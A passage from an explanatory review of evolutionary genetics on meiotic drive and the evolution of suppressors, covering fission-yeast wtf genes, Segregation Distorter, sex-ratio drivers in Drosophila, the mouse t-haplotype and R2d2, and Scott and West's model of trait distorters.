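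A second cross tested whether *wtf18-2* protects every spore. The two genes were at their usual loci on one chromosome, far enough apart for crossing over to produce spores with both genes, either one or neither. If *wtf18-2* protected every spore, those with neither gene should have been as common as those with both, but they were only about an eighth as common. The driver *wtf13* was in 72.7% of the surviving spores, compared with 87% in similar yeast without *wtf18-2*, and *wtf18-2* was in 73.4%.

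The reason is clearest when the two genes are unlinked. A cell with one copy of each produces four kinds of spore in equal numbers: with both genes, with only *wtf13*, with only *wtf18-2* and with neither. If the poison kills only the spores with neither, each gene is in two of the three surviving kinds, so m is two-thirds for both. Without the suppressor, half of the spores would die instead of a quarter, and every survivor would carry *wtf13*.

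Both kinds of spore with *wtf18-2* survive, but only one of the two kinds without it does, so in these cells *wtf18-2* leaves twice as many copies as the ordinary allele at its locus. The unlinked suppressor in Veller's example had an advantage of only 0.125%, which came from healthier offspring. *wtf18-2* limits *wtf13* but also gains directly from the deaths that *wtf13* causes. When the researchers paired it with a version of *wtf13* that made only the poison, *wtf18-2* reached 96% of the surviving spores.

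### Losing the target

A mutation that shortens a second chromosome's array of *Responder* repeats enough makes that chromosome resistant to SD, but *Sd-RanGAP* still destroys sperm with sensitive chromosomes. The resistant chromosome benefits directly because its own sperm survive. In this way it resembles tightly linked suppressors, which Veller found usually have the advantage.

The benefit depends on how common SD is. If a fraction q of second chromosomes are SD, a sensitive chromosome in a male has a chance q of being paired with one, and then it reaches hardly any of his offspring instead of half. Only half of all second chromosomes are in males, so the average disadvantage is about q/2. Chang and colleagues report that SD's frequency is below 10% in every population. If it were 4%, a short array would have an advantage of about 2% and, while rare, would double in frequency in roughly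 35 generations.

A short array can therefore spread only if it lowers the fly's fitness by less than about half of SD's frequency. The actual reduction is poorly known. Very short arrays were rare in the North Carolina strains that Chang and colleagues tested, as expected if losing the repeats harms the fly. But suppressors elsewhere in the genome could also explain this rarity, because they reduce the damage that SD does to sensitive chromosomes.

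### Changing the machinery of meiosis

In mice, an enlarged centromere can increase a chromosome's chance of entering the egg. Because all chromosomes use the same proteins to attach their centromeres to the cell's fibres, a change in one of these proteins might stop many such drivers at once. It would probably not stop Ab10, whose knobs move without these proteins.

An experiment with fruit flies shows how fair transmission can depend on shared machinery. In *B chromosomes reveal a female meiotic drive suppression system in Drosophila melanogaster*, Hanlon and Hawley (2023) studied B chromosomes, small extra chromosomes that a fly does not need. These had appeared in a single laboratory stock and multiplied to 10 to 12 per fly in under 20 years. Flies in this stock had a rearranged third chromosome called *TM3* and only one working copy of *matrimony*, a gene that helps females separate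 chromosomes that have not crossed over. The researchers counted the B chromosomes in mothers and their daughters to test whether either change had caused the increase.

| Mother | Average share of her B chromosomes that a daughter inherited |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% |
| *TM3* only | 53% |
| One copy of *matrimony* missing | 57% |
| *TM3* and one copy of *matrimony* missing | 69% |
| As above, with a working *matrimony* gene added | 54% |

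Strong drive required both changes, and restoring the missing *matrimony* gene almost eliminated the drive. In the females with the strongest drive, nearly 80% of developing eggs had abnormally arranged B chromosomes, compared with at most 15% in ordinary females and in those with only one of the changes.

Hanlon and Hawley propose that *matrimony* is part of a system that suppresses drive. The experiment is good evidence that the gene helps keep transmission fair, but it does not show that selection favoured the gene for that reason. When one copy of the gene is missing, chromosome 4 also separates incorrectly in about 30% of cases, so selection would maintain *matrimony* even without drivers. The same result suggests that changing shared machinery is risky because it can disrupt the inheritance of chromosomes that do not drive.

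### Suppressors made from copies of drivers

By 2018, geneticists had isolated four suppressors: *Nmy*, *Tmy*, *wtf18-2* and *Spok1*, a gene in the fungus *Podospora*. All four resemble the drivers they suppress. *Genetic conflict and the origin of multigene families* gives another example, the *Su(Ste)* repeats in *D. melanogaster*, which produce small RNAs that silence related genes. But the sample may be biased, because Bravo Núñez and colleagues found *wtf18-2* by searching for genes similar to *wtf13*.

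The pattern is also to be expected because a copy of a driver already has the matching sequence that silencing requires, and an antidote seems to need part of the same protein sequence as the poison. Thousands of ordinary genes might contain nothing that matches a new driver, but a single copy of that driver, inserted almost anywhere in the genome, could become a suppressor. The supply of suppressors therefore depends partly on how often drivers are copied, as well as on how many genes they harm. Copying can also create new drivers, as when *Dox* arose as a copy of *MDox*.

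Suppressors that rely on a match usually work only against the driver they match. *Nmy* has no effect on the Paris driver, another X-linked driver in *D. simulans*. In yeast, the ordinary *wtf18* gene cannot suppress *wtf13*, although its protein is 88% identical to the *wtf13* poison. The protein from *wtf18-2*, which can suppress *wtf13*, is 92% identical. Replacing one amino acid near the end of the *wtf18-2* protein with two others stopped it from working. Removing one short repeated segment from *wtf13* left it able to drive but allowed the ordinary *wtf18* to suppress it.

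The suppressors are not completely specific. Vedanayagam and colleagues found that males lacking *Nmy* had a larger excess of daughters at 22 °C and 25 °C when they were also missing one copy of *Tmy*. *Tmy* therefore seems to provide some backup against *Dox* and *MDox*, but too little to prevent strong drive when *Nmy* is missing.

### What suppression costs

In Scott and West's model, an unlinked suppressor spreads only if it reduces fitness by less than the distortion it prevents would. They suggest that silencing might use energy or sometimes affect the wrong genes, but assume, based on earlier work, that the harm is probably small. This is plausible because a fly already has the machinery for RNA interference, so one more hairpin RNA should reduce fitness only slightly.

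How much a suppressor can reduce fitness and still spread depends on the driver. Scott and West consider distorters that do their full harm in a single copy. If such a distorter reduces fitness by 10%, a suppressor can spread as long as it reduces fitness by less than 10%. In Veller's example, where the driver is weak and harms only organisms with two copies, the limit was 0.125%.

Few experiments have measured how much a suppressor harms its carrier. Tao and colleagues examined males with a defective *Dox*, which don't need *Nmy*. Those with and without *Nmy* both had 54% daughters and normal-looking sperm. *Nmy* therefore does no obvious damage to sperm, but the researchers did not compare the flies' survival or total number of offspring. In yeast without *wtf13*, *wtf18-2* reduced fertility in one strain but not in the strain where it had arisen, so the same suppressor may do more harm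 in some strains than in others.

Silencing can also affect genes other than the driver. Zamani, Jarva and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent regulatory impacts of endogenous siRNAs on host mRNAs in testis*, found that a match of 16 letters in a row could be enough for a small RNA to silence a gene. In the testes of *D. simulans*, abundant small RNAs from hairpins reduced the RNA of about 30 genes. The researchers think some of this silencing may be necessary for making sperm, and they did not measure its effect on fitness, so it isn't clear whether it is harmful.

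In *The suppression of a selfish genetic element increases a male's mating success* (2023), Lyth, Betancourt and colleagues tested a suppressor of an X-linked driver in another fruit fly, *Drosophila subobscura*. Among males without the driver, those from a line with the suppressor mated as often as those from two lines without it. Males with both the driver and the suppressor mated in 71% of trials, compared with 59% for ordinary males. The suppressor therefore did not reduce mating success in these trials, but they used a single suppressing line and covered only part of a male's life. In North Africa the suppressor's frequency is only 1 to 5%, even though the driver has stayed near 20% for decades, so Lyth and colleagues suspect that the suppressor does some harm their trials did not detect. Males with both the driver and the suppressor sometimes have abnormal testes, which may be part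 of that harm.

None of these experiments could have detected a 0.1% reduction in fitness, which would be enough to remove most of the advantage in Veller's example. Detecting such a small difference in one generation would require counting roughly 16 million offspring. But if flies with and without the suppressor competed for 100 generations in the absence of the driver, the difference would grow to about 10%, which a large laboratory experiment could detect.

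## Suppression in wild populations, and drivers that escaped it

If selection favours suppressors, as Leigh argued, they should be common in populations that have long had a harmful driver. Several species of fruit fly fit this prediction. But the t-haplotype in mice and the SR chromosome in *D. pseudoobscura* have each lasted for more than a million years, and geneticists have not yet agreed that any wild population carries a suppressor of either.

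### Suppressors of SD in North Carolina

In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang and colleagues tested 90 inbred strains descended from wild flies in Raleigh, North Carolina. They crossed each strain to flies with SD-Mad, a strong SD chromosome from Wisconsin. The chromosome also carried a mutation that curls the wings, so they could see which offspring inherited it.

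Chang and colleagues made each cross in both directions, because a son gets his X chromosome from his mother. Sons of mothers from the North Carolina strain had that strain's X, while sons of mothers from the SD stock had an X without suppressors. Either way, the sons had an SD chromosome paired with the strain's second chromosome, and one of their two third chromosomes came from the strain. The researchers mated 5 to 10 sons from each cross with two females each and counted the offspring. Without suppressors, all the offspring inherited SD-Mad, so the researchers took an m below 0.9 as evidence of suppression.

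Insensitive targets were rare. The strains averaged about 950 to 1,800 *Rsp* repeats, depending on the counting method, and the only exceptions were the two strains mentioned earlier. Only one of the three methods found fewer than 100 repeats in those two, but the nearly fair transmission in their crosses supports that count.

Among the other 88 strains, 74 (84%) brought m below 0.9 when the sons had the strain's own X. With the suppressor-free X, 51 (58%) still did, so suppression in the other 23 of those 74 strains depended on the X. The table gives the results for each chromosome.

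| Chromosome | Evidence | Estimated share with a suppressor | Linked to SD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | SD was weaker with the strain's own X in 46 of 88 strains | At least 52% | No |
| Second | 6 of 9 isolated chromosomes suppressed SD | 39% | Yes |
| Third | 3 of 7 isolated chromosomes suppressed SD | 25% | No |
| Y | SD was never weaker with the strain's own Y | None found | No |

The figures for the second and third chromosomes are rough. Chang and colleagues isolated these chromosomes only from strains that suppressed SD without their own X. The 39% and 25% in the table are 6/9 and 3/7 multiplied by the 58% of strains that did so. With so few chromosomes, the true shares could be about 17 to 54% for the second and 6 to 47% for the third. The comparison may also favor the X, because a male has only one X and a recessive suppressor on it takes effect, whereas the crosses could reveal only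 dominant suppressors on the second and third chromosomes.

Chang and colleagues report in their abstract that 52 of 90 strains had suppressors, but this count does not appear in their results. It is close to the number of strains that suppressed SD without their own X (51), or it may be a confusion with the percentage that had a suppressor on the X (52%). In total, 74 of 88 strains had a suppressor on at least one chromosome. In the revised abstract of August 2026, they write only that over half of the strains had suppressors, which fits all of these figures.

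SD is on the second chromosome, so suppressors on the X and third chromosomes are unlinked to it. At least 46 of the 88 strains had an unlinked suppressor, as Leigh's argument predicts. A suppressor anywhere on the second chromosome is linked to SD, because male flies have no crossing over, so the average r for the two sexes cannot exceed 1/4. In an SD male, such a suppressor is on the chromosome that SD acts against, so it directly protects its own copies. Some of these second chromosomes may lack a suppressor and be less sensitive only because they have fewer *Rsp* repeats. SD was generally weaker against strains with fewer repeats.

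### What a suppressor does for a male with SD

Chang and colleagues then examined a strong suppressor on the X chromosome of one strain. They let this X cross over with an X that had no suppressor, and tested 239 of the resulting chromosomes in SD males. About 54% suppressed SD, and the values of m clustered around 0.55 and 1, as expected if a single locus causes most of the effect. They narrowed the locus to a region of about 350,000 DNA letters containing 88 genes. The suppressor may be the same gene that *Analysis of a Strong Suppressor of Segregation Distorter in Drosophila melanogaster* located in a laboratory strain, since the two regions overlap slightly.

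SD males with this suppressor averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for those without it. The suppressor must therefore rescue sperm that SD would have disabled, because killing the sperm that carry SD would have lowered m without increasing the number of offspring.

Veller's model leaves out this direct benefit because it assumes that drive does not reduce fertility. Suppose SD's frequency is 4%, so about 8% of males carry one copy, and each of them fathers 104 young instead of 225. An X chromosome with the suppressor then does about 4.5% better in males than one without it. Only a third of X chromosomes are in males, so its average advantage is about 1.5%, roughly 12 times the suppressor's advantage in Veller's example. The benefit would be smaller in the wild if males with SD usually had enough sperm for the few matings they got.

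The X must carry at least one other suppressor locus, because none of the 4,983 DNA variants that might mark this suppressor occurred in more than half of the 39 strains with strong X-linked suppression. Herbette and colleagues had already noticed weak X-linked suppressors in three strains from the same collection. In one strain, the suppressor raised the proportion of badly packed sperm in storage from under 2% to about 30%. It evidently let more damaged sperm survive the testis's quality check without fully repairing them.

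### Did SD cause the suppressors to spread?

Suppressors of SD are common outside North Carolina too. *Meiotic drive in natural populations of Drosophila melanogaster 9* (Hartl, 1970) reported them on 85% of X chromosomes in Madison, Wisconsin, where SD was also present. As in the later survey, Hartl found none on the Y.

Neither survey can establish that SD made these alleles common. Chang and colleagues note that suppressors are also frequent in a Texas population that has no SD, although not in Japan. Disrupting any of many genes can change SD's strength, so some suppressors may be ordinary variants that became common for another reason and happen to interfere with drive. Or SD may once have been present in Texas and disappeared after suppressors spread. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to identify the genes and determine when the suppressing alleles became common.

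It is also uncertain how much the suppressors do to keep SD rare, which the paper's title treats as settled. A rough calculation suggests that they could do a great deal. A wild male with SD has one X, one ordinary second chromosome and two third chromosomes. If suppressors occur on them independently, at the estimated frequencies, the chance that he has none is

0.48 × 0.61 × 0.75² ≈ 0.16.

If SD drove completely in these males and not at all in others, its average δ across both sexes would be about 0.08. It could then spread only if a single copy reduced fitness by less than about 8%, compared with one-third without suppressors. The real limit is higher, because many males classed as suppressing SD still pass it to well over half of their young.

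SD also harms flies in other ways, which might keep it rare even without suppressors. Chang and colleagues tested only one SD chromosome, which came from a different part of the country. Since SD-Mad and SD-5 disable sperm by partly different routes, the same strains might respond differently to the SD chromosomes found in their own populations. Researchers could measure the suppressors' effect by releasing SD into large laboratory populations with and without suppressors, then tracking its frequency.

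### Suppressors that followed a driver within years

The Paris driver of *D. simulans* provides better evidence of cause, because biologists saw the driver arrive before the suppressors spread. Price and colleagues describe how this X-linked driver spread from southeast Africa over about two decades, reaching populations in the Indian Ocean and moving north through East Africa to Egypt. Wherever it arrived, it quickly became common and produced a large excess of females. Within years, suppressors on the Y and on the non-sex chromosomes spread too and restored a normal sex ratio. In 2019 the driver and its suppressors were still spreading across North Africa and into Asia and Europe.

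Suppressors of a common sex-ratio driver have a much larger advantage than the one in Veller's example, because the driver makes males scarce. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if females outnumber males two to one, the average male leaves twice as many young as the average female. A suppressor that changes a parent's brood from all daughters to equal numbers of sons and daughters then gives that parent 50% more grandchildren.

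The size of the advantage depends on how common the driver is. Suppose that a fraction f of males have only daughters because of the driver, and that they are otherwise as fertile as the rest. Males then make up (1 − f)/2 of the population, so a son leaves (1 + f)/(1 − f) times as many young as a daughter. If a daughter counts as 1, the average offspring of a male with a fair sex ratio is worth 1/(1 − f). The average over all males without a suppressor is 1 + f, because some of them have only daughters. Dividing the first value by the second gives 1/(1 − f²), so the suppressor's advantage in males is f²/(1 − f²). Only half of its copies come through fathers, which makes its overall advantage about

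f² / [2(1 − f²)].

If a third of males carry the driver, the suppressor's advantage is about 6%, and a rare suppressor doubles in frequency in about 11 generations. If only 5% of males carry the driver, the advantage is 0.13%, about the same as in Veller's example, and doubling takes about 550 generations. An unlinked suppressor therefore gains little until the driver is common, which helps explain why suppressors of Paris lagged behind the driver and then spread quickly.

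A suppressor on the Y has a larger advantage from the start. In a male with the driver, an unprotected Y reaches no offspring, so the advantage of a resistant Y is about f/(1 − f). When f is 0.05, this is about 5%, roughly 40 times the advantage of a suppressor on a non-sex chromosome. But the Y has few genes that could mutate into suppressors.

The suppressing alleles may have already been present in the population rather than arising as new mutations. Chang and colleagues cite work on the Y chromosomes of *D. simulans* as evidence that resistance to sex-ratio drive can come from existing variation. This would make a rapid response easier, since the population would not have to wait for a mutation to arise and escape loss by chance.

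In other species suppression is partial or uncommon. Jaenike found wild *Drosophila quinaria* with alleles that only partly suppress an X-linked driver (*Suppression of sex-ratio meiotic drive and the maintenance of Y-chromosome polymorphism*, 1999). Some of these alleles were on the Y, and others were probably on non-sex chromosomes. Lyth, Gill and colleagues found suppression in about 13.5% of their wild-derived samples of North African *Drosophila subobscura* (*Suppression of sex-ratio drive in Drosophila subobscura*, 2025). That is higher than the earlier estimate of 1 to 5% for a suppressor in this species, but low for a population where the driver has been common since at least the 1960s.

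### Selection experiments

Resistance can evolve even faster in laboratory populations than in wild ones. Price and colleagues report that it can appear within a single generation against synthetic drivers built with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. These drivers cut a particular DNA sequence on the partner chromosome so that the cell copies the driver into the gap. Sometimes the cell instead changes the sequence while repairing the cut, and the driver can no longer recognise it.

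Such experiments only weakly support the parliament of genes. The resistant allele is at the driver's own target, and the driver often creates it by cutting. An experiment on SD that the geneticist Terrence Lyttle published in 1979 is closer to Leigh's idea, because genetic modifiers of drive accumulated in laboratory populations of flies.

In the SR experiments described earlier, females evolved to mate with more males. This reduces the driver's success, but a male with SR still has no fertile sons. Selection can thus produce a defence other than a suppressor. If that defence keeps the driver rare, it also weakens selection for a suppressor, because that selection depends on the square of f.

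### Drivers that appear only in crosses

A completely suppressed driver has no visible effect, but it can become active again when a cross separates it from its suppressors. Presgraves and colleagues count three hidden sex-ratio systems in *D. simulans*, including the *Dox* driver, which *Nmy* silences. Geneticists found another hidden driver, *Overdrive*, by crossing *D. pseudoobscura* from the United States with an isolated subspecies from near Bogotá, Colombia.

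Within the Bogotá subspecies, sex ratios are normal. When its females mate with males from the United States, the hybrid sons are almost sterile. As these sons age, they produce a few working sperm, and their offspring are mostly daughters. Edvalson and Larracuente (2025), in *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*, report that both the sterility and the excess of daughters map to *Overdrive*, a single locus on the Bogotá X.

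Crosses can also expose a driver that reached fixation without being suppressed, because the other population still has chromosomes susceptible to it. Scott and West interpret distortion that appears only in hybrids as a sign that suppression is usual. That inference is sound for a strong driver on the X, because a population could not survive its fixation without some form of resistance. On other chromosomes, a driver can reach fixation without threatening the population, and a cross does not show whether it did so or was suppressed.

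The fungus *Podospora anserina* may be an example of unopposed fixation. According to Presgraves and colleagues, the spore killer *Spok2* was probably once fixed there, and 13.4% of strains now have a deletion in its place. Its relatives *Spok3* and *Spok4* are still active, so spores regularly die in crosses between strains with different sets of these genes.

Crosses between strains of fission yeast can also be sterile, because each strain has *wtf* poisons for which the other lacks an antidote. The differences between these genes could have evolved without suppressors, although they resemble the result of a race with them. Edvalson and Larracuente describe a model by López Hernández and colleagues in which selection can favour a duplicate driver that diverges from the original even without a suppressor. A duplicate with a different poison can kill spores that carry only the original driver's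 antidote.

### The t-haplotype and the question of background

The t-haplotype has probably existed in house mice for 1.5 to 2 million years, according to Manser and colleagues, and geneticists have studied it since the 1920s. Presgraves and colleagues write that it has no known suppressor, but they cite a 1986 paper by Gummere and colleagues as a possible exception. That paper reports that the transmission of t-haplotypes depends on the partner copy of chromosome 17 and on the rest of the genome. Charron and colleagues likewise specify that males pass the t-haplotype to as many as 99% of their offspring on a "permissive" genetic background.

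Some alleles therefore weaken the t-haplotype. Laboratory experiments on *Tiam2* support this, since disabling the ordinary chromosome's copy of that one gene weakened a partial t-haplotype. But nobody has shown that selection made such an allele common in wild mice because it counters the t-haplotype, and drive is still strong in wild males.

Suppressors of the t-haplotype may be scarce partly because the t-haplotype itself is rare. Multiple mating and other disadvantages keep it well below its predicted frequency, so most copies of a suppressor would be in mice with no driver to suppress. If the suppressor also did some harm, that harm could easily outweigh its benefit. But rarity does not explain why suppressors also seem to be missing from populations where carriers are fairly common.

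### Five explanations for the unsuppressed SR chromosome

SR is harder to reconcile with Leigh's argument because it is more than a million years old and occurs in a species with populations in the hundreds of thousands, yet nobody has found a suppressor that works against it. Price and colleagues considered five possible reasons why.

Geneticists may have overlooked a suppressor. Price and colleagues think this unlikely, because large studies in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s examined populations with SR, where suppressors should be most common. The flies also disperse widely, so a successful suppressor should have reached many populations, as happened with Paris. *D. subobscura* gives some reason for caution, however. Price and colleagues included its driver among those with a puzzling lack of suppression, six years before Lyth and colleagues published their survey.

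Near the border between the United States and Mexico, SR does enough harm for selection to favour a suppressor. If 30% of males there carry SR, the formula above gives an unlinked suppressor an advantage of about 5%, before counting the sperm it saves or the poor fertility of females with two copies of SR. Further north SR is much rarer, and selection for a suppressor should be correspondingly weak, but a suppressor needs to become established in only one region.

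The Bogotá subspecies of *D. pseudoobscura* completely suppresses *Overdrive*, which is evidence against the idea that the species is unusually bad at producing suppressors, for example because its RNA interference works poorly. Other *Drosophila* species also have drivers whose distribution has changed little for decades, so a peculiarity of one species would not explain the whole pattern.

A mutation that suppresses SR might not have occurred yet. Price and colleagues doubt this because SR is old and the flies are numerous. A rough calculation supports them for simple mutations. In a population of 200,000 flies, with about three mutations per billion DNA letters per generation, any given letter should mutate about once every 800 generations. *D. pseudoobscura* has had several million generations since SR arose, so every such change must have happened thousands of times. If a new suppressor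 gave a 5% advantage, it would have about a one in ten chance of not being lost at random. The explanation can work only if suppressing SR requires a much rarer event, such as the copying and partial duplication that produced *Nmy*, or several changes at once.

Finally, SR may have become almost impossible to suppress. Its inversions cover more than two-thirds of the X and keep more than 2,100 genes together. Fuller, Koury and colleagues (2020), in *Extensive Recombination Suppression and Epistatic Selection Causes Chromosome-Wide Differentiation*, attribute the differences along this chromosome partly to selection for combinations of alleles that work together. Price and colleagues imagine a simple driver that repeatedly meets a new suppressor and acquires an allele that defeats it. The inversions would preserve each added allele. Suppressors that no longer worked would gradually disappear,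 and a new one would have to overcome all the alleles SR had accumulated.

Price and colleagues raise a problem with their own idea. If the old suppressors have gone, SR's defences against them are useless, so mutations should destroy those defences or simpler versions of SR should replace the present one.

### Evidence of earlier suppression

Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2026), in *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome*, offer a possible solution to this difficulty. They reconstructed SR's history and concluded that it probably includes a period of suppression followed by escape. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported that suppressors of the ancestral SR chromosome still exist in the species. If so, the defences are still useful, because a version of SR that lost them could be suppressed again, and selection would remove it.

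So suppressors have not been found because SR changed after the rest of the genome had responded to it, and no new suppressor that works has evolved yet. In the earlier version, Ridges and colleagues attributed the delay to a shortage of suitable mutations. In the published abstract, they write more cautiously that the lack of resistance may be temporary.

Crosses with the Bogotá subspecies fit this history, though they do not confirm it. Edvalson and Larracuente describe work by Bladen and colleagues, who found that hybrid sons with SR and a Bogotá father still produce offspring with a distorted sex ratio, so the Bogotá genome seems to have no dominant suppressor of SR. When the researchers bred SR into flies whose other chromosomes all came from Bogotá, most of the sons were sterile, whereas sons with an ordinary X from the United States were fertile. SR may kill every sperm in these flies,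 including those that carry it, because the flies lack an old suppressor that the American flies still have. Nobody has yet identified the genes responsible for the sterility.

A claim that the absence of suppressors is temporary is hard to test, because it sets no date by which a new one should appear. SR's frequency has hardly changed over eighty years of observation, which cover more than 500 generations. That is a short time compared with SR's age, but there are no earlier observations.

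The *wtf* genes have lasted for over 100 million years, far longer than SR. Presgraves and colleagues explain that the genes persist partly by moving to new places in the genome, where they can start to drive again. Individual drivers may therefore be short-lived even though the family is ancient. By contrast, SR and the t-haplotype have each remained in place as a single block.

### A sweep that finished before suppression began

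Some drivers may spread too fast for suppressors to have any effect. *R2d2*, a region of mouse chromosome 2, can contain many copies of the gene *Cwc22*. With seven or more copies, it can enter more than half of a female's eggs. Didion, Morgan and colleagues (2015), in *A Multi-Megabase Copy Number Gain Causes Maternal Transmission Ratio Distortion*, identified the extra copies as the cause of the bias.

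In one laboratory population, the high-copy version of *R2d2* rose in frequency from 50% to 85% in ten generations and reached fixation by the fifteenth. If it did no harm, the rise to 85% would require only that heterozygous females passed it to about 67% of their offspring on average (m ≈ 0.67). A suppressor with a 5% advantage would only have doubled in frequency over those 15 generations.

Yet alleles that block *R2d2* apparently exist. Depending on the rest of her genome, a female with one copy of the driver may pass it to between 50 and 95% of her offspring. Such variation could help selection respond to a driver, as it may have done in *D. simulans*, but only if the driver spreads slowly enough.

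*R2d2* also harms its carriers only for a limited time. When it fails to exclude the ordinary chromosome 2, an egg can end up with both, and the resulting embryo dies. Once the driver is fixed, no ordinary chromosome is left to exclude, so the deaths stop, and so does any selection for a suppressor. *R2d2* has spread in wild mice in several parts of the world, but its fate there may differ, because the laboratory population was small and the driver started at a frequency of 50%.

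### The drivers that geneticists miss

After a sweep like this, a geneticist who studied only that population would find fair transmission at *R2d2*. Presgraves and colleagues list other drivers that are easy to miss, including those that have reached fixation, those that suppressors have silenced, weak ones, and those on non-sex chromosomes without a visible mutation nearby. Researchers noticed the best-known drivers because they skewed sex ratios, distorted the inheritance of a visible trait or left dead spores.

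Harmless drivers are probably missing from the record too, because they would reach fixation very quickly, as Manser and colleagues point out. The known drivers are therefore disproportionately harmful as well as strong.

Geneticists are also more likely to find drivers that stay active for longer. Suppose that 1,000 drivers arise in a species over a million generations. Of these, 999 are fixed or suppressed within 200 generations, and one persists unsuppressed for the whole period. At any given moment, an average of only 0.2 of the short-lived drivers would be active, along with the persistent one. Geneticists would probably find only the persistent driver, and they would learn almost nothing from it about the other 999.

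SR and the t-haplotype may be survivors of this kind, so their existence does not show that suppression usually fails. But the same example does not support Leigh's argument either, because transmission would look equally fair whether all 999 short-lived drivers had been suppressed or all had reached fixation at the organism's expense. Drivers that reappear in crosses show that suppression is common enough to find repeatedly, but not what proportion of drivers it stops.

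Price and colleagues call for a less biased sample of drivers, including weak drivers and those in species that geneticists rarely study. Edvalson and Larracuente suggest large-scale sequencing of gametes or of many pooled offspring, which can detect small departures from fair transmission without a visible marker. This would find active drivers, but would miss fixed or fully suppressed ones unless researchers also crossed different populations.

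Presgraves and colleagues propose searching genome sequences for traces of old conflicts over drive. In mice, the related genes *Slxl1* on the X and *Sly* on the Y have both multiplied into many copies, as might happen if a driver and its suppressor each gained an advantage by making more of their product. But a driver that is fixed or fully suppressed no longer gains from driving, and mutations then begin to destroy it. Fixed and suppressed drivers may leave similar remains, so researchers would also need to find the suppressor, or the chromosomes the driver once acted against, to learn how the conflict ended.

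## Whether the majority of the genome prevails in the long run

The known drivers are a poor guide to how often suppression succeeds. Scott and West used a model of the whole genome to ask how far selfish genes would shift an organism's traits, on average over evolutionary time, if new selfish genes and new suppressors kept arising. They concluded that the majority of the genome usually prevails, but this conclusion covers only some selfish genes and depends on how quickly suppressors arise.

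### Genes that gain by changing a trait

The model concerns trait distorters, selfish genes that get passed on more often by shifting a trait away from the value best for the organism. An X-linked driver that destroys Y-carrying sperm is a trait distorter because it spreads by making its carrier's offspring female.

Genes can also gain from a changed trait when meiosis is fair. *The meaning of intragenomic conflict* (Gardner and Úbeda, 2017) considers a male who could help his mother's other offspring, nearly all of which have different fathers. His X chromosome came from his mother, so each of these half-siblings has a one in two chance of carrying a copy of any gene on it. For a gene on an ordinary chromosome the chance is only one in four, because half the time he inherited that gene from his father. A gene leaves more copies if the benefit of helping, multiplied by this chance, exceeds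 the male's own loss. If his loss is 30% of the benefit, selection on X-linked genes favours helping (0.5 > 0.3), while selection on most of his other genes opposes it (0.25 < 0.3).

In Leigh's terms, the X chromosome is a cabal for more helping here, though it may belong to the commonwealth for another trait. Gardner and Úbeda argue that genes come into conflict when they differ in which parent they came from, which offspring they will reach, or what kind of organism they are likely to be in. Most of the genome consists of ordinary genes that hardly differ in these respects, so selection rarely pulls them in different directions, and a commonwealth that can oppose a cabal depends on this agreement.

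Scott and West deliberately left out killers such as SD, along with transposons. SD gains by ruining rival sperm, not by changing any trait of the fly. Any harm this does to the fly also harms SD, so an allele that reduced the harm without weakening drive would benefit both SD and the rest of the genome. A killer could also arise at any locus, so no fixed minority of the genome stands to gain from killing.

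The exclusion is reasonable, but it omits a real conflict from the model. SD destroys half the sperm of a male that carries it, so a gene on another chromosome gains by preventing this, at SD's expense. The model therefore provides no evidence about whether the majority prevails over SD, the t-haplotype, the *wtf* genes or Ab10. It does apply to drivers that skew the sex ratio, such as *Dox*, Paris and SR.

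### When a suppressor is worth its cost

Scott and West measure a distorter's strength by k, the distance it moves the trait from the organism's optimum. In their general model, the distorter is a driver that reduces fitness by a fraction c even in a single copy, so once it begins to spread, it goes to fixation unless something suppresses it. Both c and the drive strength, δ, increase with k.

The suppressor in the model is on another chromosome. One copy blocks the distorter completely, but producing the suppression costs the organism a fraction u of its fitness. Once the distorter is fixed, an ordinary organism has a fitness of 1 − c and one with the suppressor has a fitness of 1 − u. While the suppressor is rare, it therefore multiplies each generation by

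(1 − u)/(1 − c),

and it spreads if u is less than c.

For many sperm killers, selection for suppressors ends at fixation, because no sperm without the killer remain to be killed. A trait distorter, by contrast, keeps shifting the trait in every organism after it fixes, so a suppressor that arises long afterward can still spread. The suppressor's advantage can also be far larger than the 0.125% in Veller's example.

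In several of their examples, Scott and West set δ equal to k and c equal to k/2. If u is 0.1, suppressors spread only against distorters with a k above 0.2, and they spread slowly when k is just above that threshold. When k is 0.22, a suppressor takes about 620 generations to go from one chromosome in 10,000 to one in ten. When k is 0.6, the same increase takes about 28. Scott and West found one exception to this pattern, which is that a stronger distorter can last longer than a weaker one if it gains much more transmission while doing hardly any more harm.

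Whether the distorter then disappears depends on when the suppressor is active. If the suppressor acts only in organisms that carry the distorter, suppression lowers their fitness and the distorter gains nothing, so selection eliminates it. If the suppressor is always active, it lowers an organism's fitness whether or not the distorter is present. The suppressor then goes to fixation, and the distorter can remain in the population without any effect.

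At equilibrium, then, a distorter should reduce an organism's fitness by no more than suppressing it would. A weak distorter can therefore do more lasting damage than a strong one. With the same figures, a distorter with a k of 0.19 escapes suppression and permanently reduces fitness by 9.5%, whereas one with a k of 0.6 reduces it by 30%, but only until a suppressor spreads.

### Why weak distorters should not stay weak

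Scott and West found that selection favours stronger distorters, even though milder ones might survive by escaping suppression. They introduced a mutant distorter that shifts the trait further than the existing one. In an organism with one copy of each, the stronger version reaches more than half of the offspring, while the organism's reduced fitness affects both versions equally. A milder mutant reaches less than half of the offspring and gets no fitness benefit in return, because the stronger version still determines the trait.

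A stronger mutant spreads if

(δ₂ − δ₁)(1 − c₂) > c₂ − c₁,

where the subscript 1 marks the existing distorter and 2 the mutant. The left side is the extra transmission, counted over the offspring that remain, and the right side is the extra loss of fitness. If δ is k and c is k/2, every stronger mutant with a k below 1 passes this test. The distorter therefore evolves past 0.2, the point at which suppressors begin to spread, long before it reaches the strength that would be best for its own transmission.

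Scott and West also simulated 2,000 organisms for 20,000 generations, with mutations that could change the strength of both the distorter and the suppressor. Across 100 runs, average distorter strength rose and then fell to almost nothing as suppression increased. Substantial distortion remained at equilibrium only if suppression itself reduced fitness and strong distortion was also best for the distorter.

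This part of the argument depends on one suppressor working equally well, and with the same loss of fitness to its carrier, against the original distorter and its stronger descendants. The yeast experiments give reason to doubt this. *wtf13* is not a trait distorter, but removing one short repeat from it changed which proteins could suppress it. A mutation that both strengthened a distorter and changed the sequence its suppressor recognises would not bring about the distorter's suppression. SR may have escaped an earlier suppressor in this way.

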